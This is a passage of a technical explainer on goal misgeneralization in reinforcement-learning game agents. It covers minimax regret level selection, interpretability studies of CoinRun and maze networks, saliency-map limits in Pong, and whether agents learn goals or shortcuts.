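Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define which levels can reveal a wrong goal. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi, c)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ on level $c$ under the intended reward, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi, c)$ its return under the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended reward:

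$$\arg\max_{\pi} J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi, c) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} J_{\text{true}}(\pi, c).$$

A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen amount. A particular policy may still do well on such a level by accident, as the script did when it collected more than half of the moved coins.

Suppose cheese is worth 1 point and lies in the corner in 99% of training levels. A policy that pursues a proxy goal, always going to the corner and never finding cheese elsewhere, earns 0.99 points on average, while a perfect policy earns 1. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at the corner-seeking policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than the tolerated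 shortfall, some policy meets the training standard and still fully pursues the proxy on new levels. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

Minimax regret training minimises the agent's highest regret on any level, so a policy that rarely fails can still score badly. The corner-seeking policy has an average regret of only 0.01, but its regret is 1 on every level where it misses the cheese. A teacher that selects the levels with the highest regret will therefore train the agent on those levels, however rare they are.

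If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level as well as possible, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets the worst-case regret below $\varepsilon$, the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets later. The designer doesn't need to know what the proxy goal is, but the teacher must be able to produce levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, and the reward must be correct on those levels.

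### How rare the levels could be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid games. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish are usually in the same cell, but in different cells on distinguishing levels. Keys and Chests resembles the game of the same name described above. Its ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

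The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained agents with none and with only those levels. They then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. They compared ordinary training on random levels with two of the methods that select levels by regret, prioritised level replay and ACCEL. They calculated regret in two ways. For a practical estimate, they subtracted the agent's recent average return from the best return achieved in any attempt at that level. For an exact value, they used a graph algorithm to compute the best possible return.

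| Training | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | about 10% | about 1% | about 10% |
| ACCEL, best return computed exactly | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The table shows the smallest share of distinguishing levels at which each method still produced agents that pursued the right goal. The lower row is the smallest nonzero share tested, so the true limit may be lower. The other regret methods fell between these extremes in the two cheese games. In Cheese in the Corner, they all succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%.

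When distinguishing levels were too rare, the agents from ordinary training competently pursued the wrong goal. They still earned high returns on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, earning high returns under the proxy reward.

Agents also failed to different degrees. In Cheese in the Corner, the researchers moved the cheese around one maze and recorded where an agent could still find it. Agents found it in more places when they were trained with better methods or on more levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. The researchers illustrate this with one training run per setting.

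Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly improved results, but two of these grid games needed about 10% with ordinary training. So a designer can't assume that 2% will be enough in another game.

### When seeking regret does not help

A regret-based method can only replay a distinguishing level if it has one. In the main experiments, ACCEL's random changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so when the training set contained none, ACCEL had none to replay. When the researchers allowed changes that could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could prevent the failure even without distinguishing levels in the training set.

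Bad estimates of regret are harder to fix. Suppose the agent opens one of three chests every time it plays a level with ten keys. Its true regret is two chests, but the practical estimate, which is its best result minus its average, is zero. On an ordinary level where the agent averages two chests but once opened three by luck, the estimate is one. The program then replays the ordinary level, which does not correct the agent's tendency to pursue keys.

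This is probably what happened in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training on random levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility made the error worse. ACCEL makes variations of whatever levels the estimate ranks highly, so it can fill its collection with the wrong ones. Prioritised level replay was less affected by the same bad estimate.

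Selecting levels by regret also assumes that the reward is correct on unusual levels, which a designer is least likely to have considered. If a platform game rewarded distance and the best route led away from the coins, this method would train the agent more thoroughly to skip them.

### What a CoinRun network detects

Inspecting a network might reveal a wrong goal before anyone builds a level that exposes it. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined an agent that had trained on CoinRun for about two billion steps and failed only one level in 200. They grouped the activity in one layer of its network into a few patterns, called features, and looked at which parts of the screen activated each one most strongly. They could label many of the features, including ones for buzzsaws, coins, the ends of platforms and long walls facing left.

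To test the labels, the researchers edited the network's weights to remove its response to the buzzsaw feature. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The feature therefore affected how the agent played, but the network also had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

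Hilton and colleagues found such features only in agents trained on many levels. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that features a person can interpret tend to arise if and only if the training levels are diverse enough. They trained two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The table shows the average results.

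| Training levels | Unseen levels finished | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The two columns rise over much the same range, which fits the idea that general features are easier to interpret than memorised details. The judgements were subjective, though. For one agent with 100 training levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging when the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

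The levels varied in some respects, but the coin was always at the end. A feature that responds to coins in such levels does not show that the agent will follow a coin elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues tested this on their CoinRun agent by comparing its value function's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no significant difference to the estimates at any stage of a level, but they were much higher near the end.

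The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value function gave its highest estimate just before the wall, yet the policy took the character through the wall and further right all 114 times it got there. The value function had learned to rate the wall highly, while the policy had learned to go right, and neither had learned to seek the coin.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

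In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which controls a mouse. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 cells at the top right. They tested the network on more than 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model with three distances as inputs predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse was more likely to go for nearby cheese, so its choice of goal depended partly on the maze.

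About halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activations marked the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activations with ones from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the policy mainly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

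The researchers could also direct the mouse by setting a single one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They could not send it everywhere, and places far from the route to the top right were harder to reach. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

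In another test, the researchers recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the activations while the mouse was moving. This made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. A similar "top-right" difference attracted the mouse to the corner when added, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away. These causal tests of how the network works show that researchers can partly control a goal without fully understanding it.

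### What saliency maps can prove

Langosco and colleagues also made saliency maps of the value function by calculating how much its estimate changes with a small change in each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They conclude only that the wall seemed more important, because the coin may still have had some influence. It was also hard to tell whether an object raised or lowered the estimate, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise it.

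In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse et al., 2024) describes an agent that easily beat its opponent. Its saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible strategy of aiming the ball past the opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could no longer return the ball.

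The opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good clue to the ball's height. An agent may use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball or to aim past the opponent, and a saliency map highlights the paddle in both cases. The map can show that the network's output is sensitive to certain pixels in a particular image, but not what the agent uses them for or how it will play when they are gone.

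*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the possibility of this shortcut. It compared agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball with agents trained against one that followed it only part of the time. Agents with the more predictable opponent did better in training, often winning with the full 21 points. The paper suggests that they used the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position, and describes them as unsuitable for playing against people.

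The problem extends beyond Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made simpler versions of Atari games and tested trained agents on them. Testing on harder versions would reveal little, since people also do worse when a game gets harder. On the simpler versions, agents with several algorithms and network designs did much worse than on the originals, while people did not. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently relied on shortcuts.

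Some policies are simple enough to read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree, a branching set of tests on the observation, as the policy for a small grid game with lava. The goal was always in the top right-hand corner. The researchers could see from the tree that the agent had learned to solve this exact layout rather than to look for the goal, and they then built levels with other layouts to test it. A large network that plays from pixels is much harder to read.

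### Goals or shortcuts

Calling what the agent learned a "goal" may suggest more than the experiments show. The CoinRun policy could consist of rules such as "go right" and "jump over obstacles" without any representation of the end of the level. The agent's policy and value function also disagreed, which makes it hard to say what the agent as a whole was pursuing. On this view, "learned shortcut" describes the evidence just as well without implying that the agent had a goal.

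Abdel Sadek and colleagues see the two ideas as related but distinguish a shortcut policy from a shortcut reward. A shortcut policy is a rule for acting that works only in familiar conditions, whereas a shortcut reward is something the agent appears to pursue competently even in new ones. The Pong agent's behaviour fits a shortcut policy. Without the opponent's paddle, it missed the ball rather than competently pursuing another goal, so this was a failure of capability by Langosco and colleagues' definition.

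The maze agents are better described as pursuing a goal than as following a fixed list of moves. In a new maze, the way to the corner may lead left or down before it leads up, so a fixed list would not get the agent there. "It goes to the corner" predicts the agent's behaviour across many layouts, and Mini and colleagues found activations that track a possible target and change the route when edited. But a single goal is too simple a description, because the same agent sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes stopped short of the corner.

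Brown and Young provide a broader test of whether agents behave as if they had stable preferences. They gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, much like a chess rating, and modelled the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although training had never required the agents to rank objects consistently. A network that simply responds more strongly to crosses than to rings would also produce a consistent ranking, so this result doesn't show how the network produces the ranking.

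In CoinRun, a level where the character has to go left to reach a path to the right-hand end would distinguish the two descriptions. An agent that pursues the end should take the detour, while one that has only learned to go right should get stuck. The permeable wall experiment supports "go right", but it tested what the agent does after reaching the end, not whether it can find another way there.
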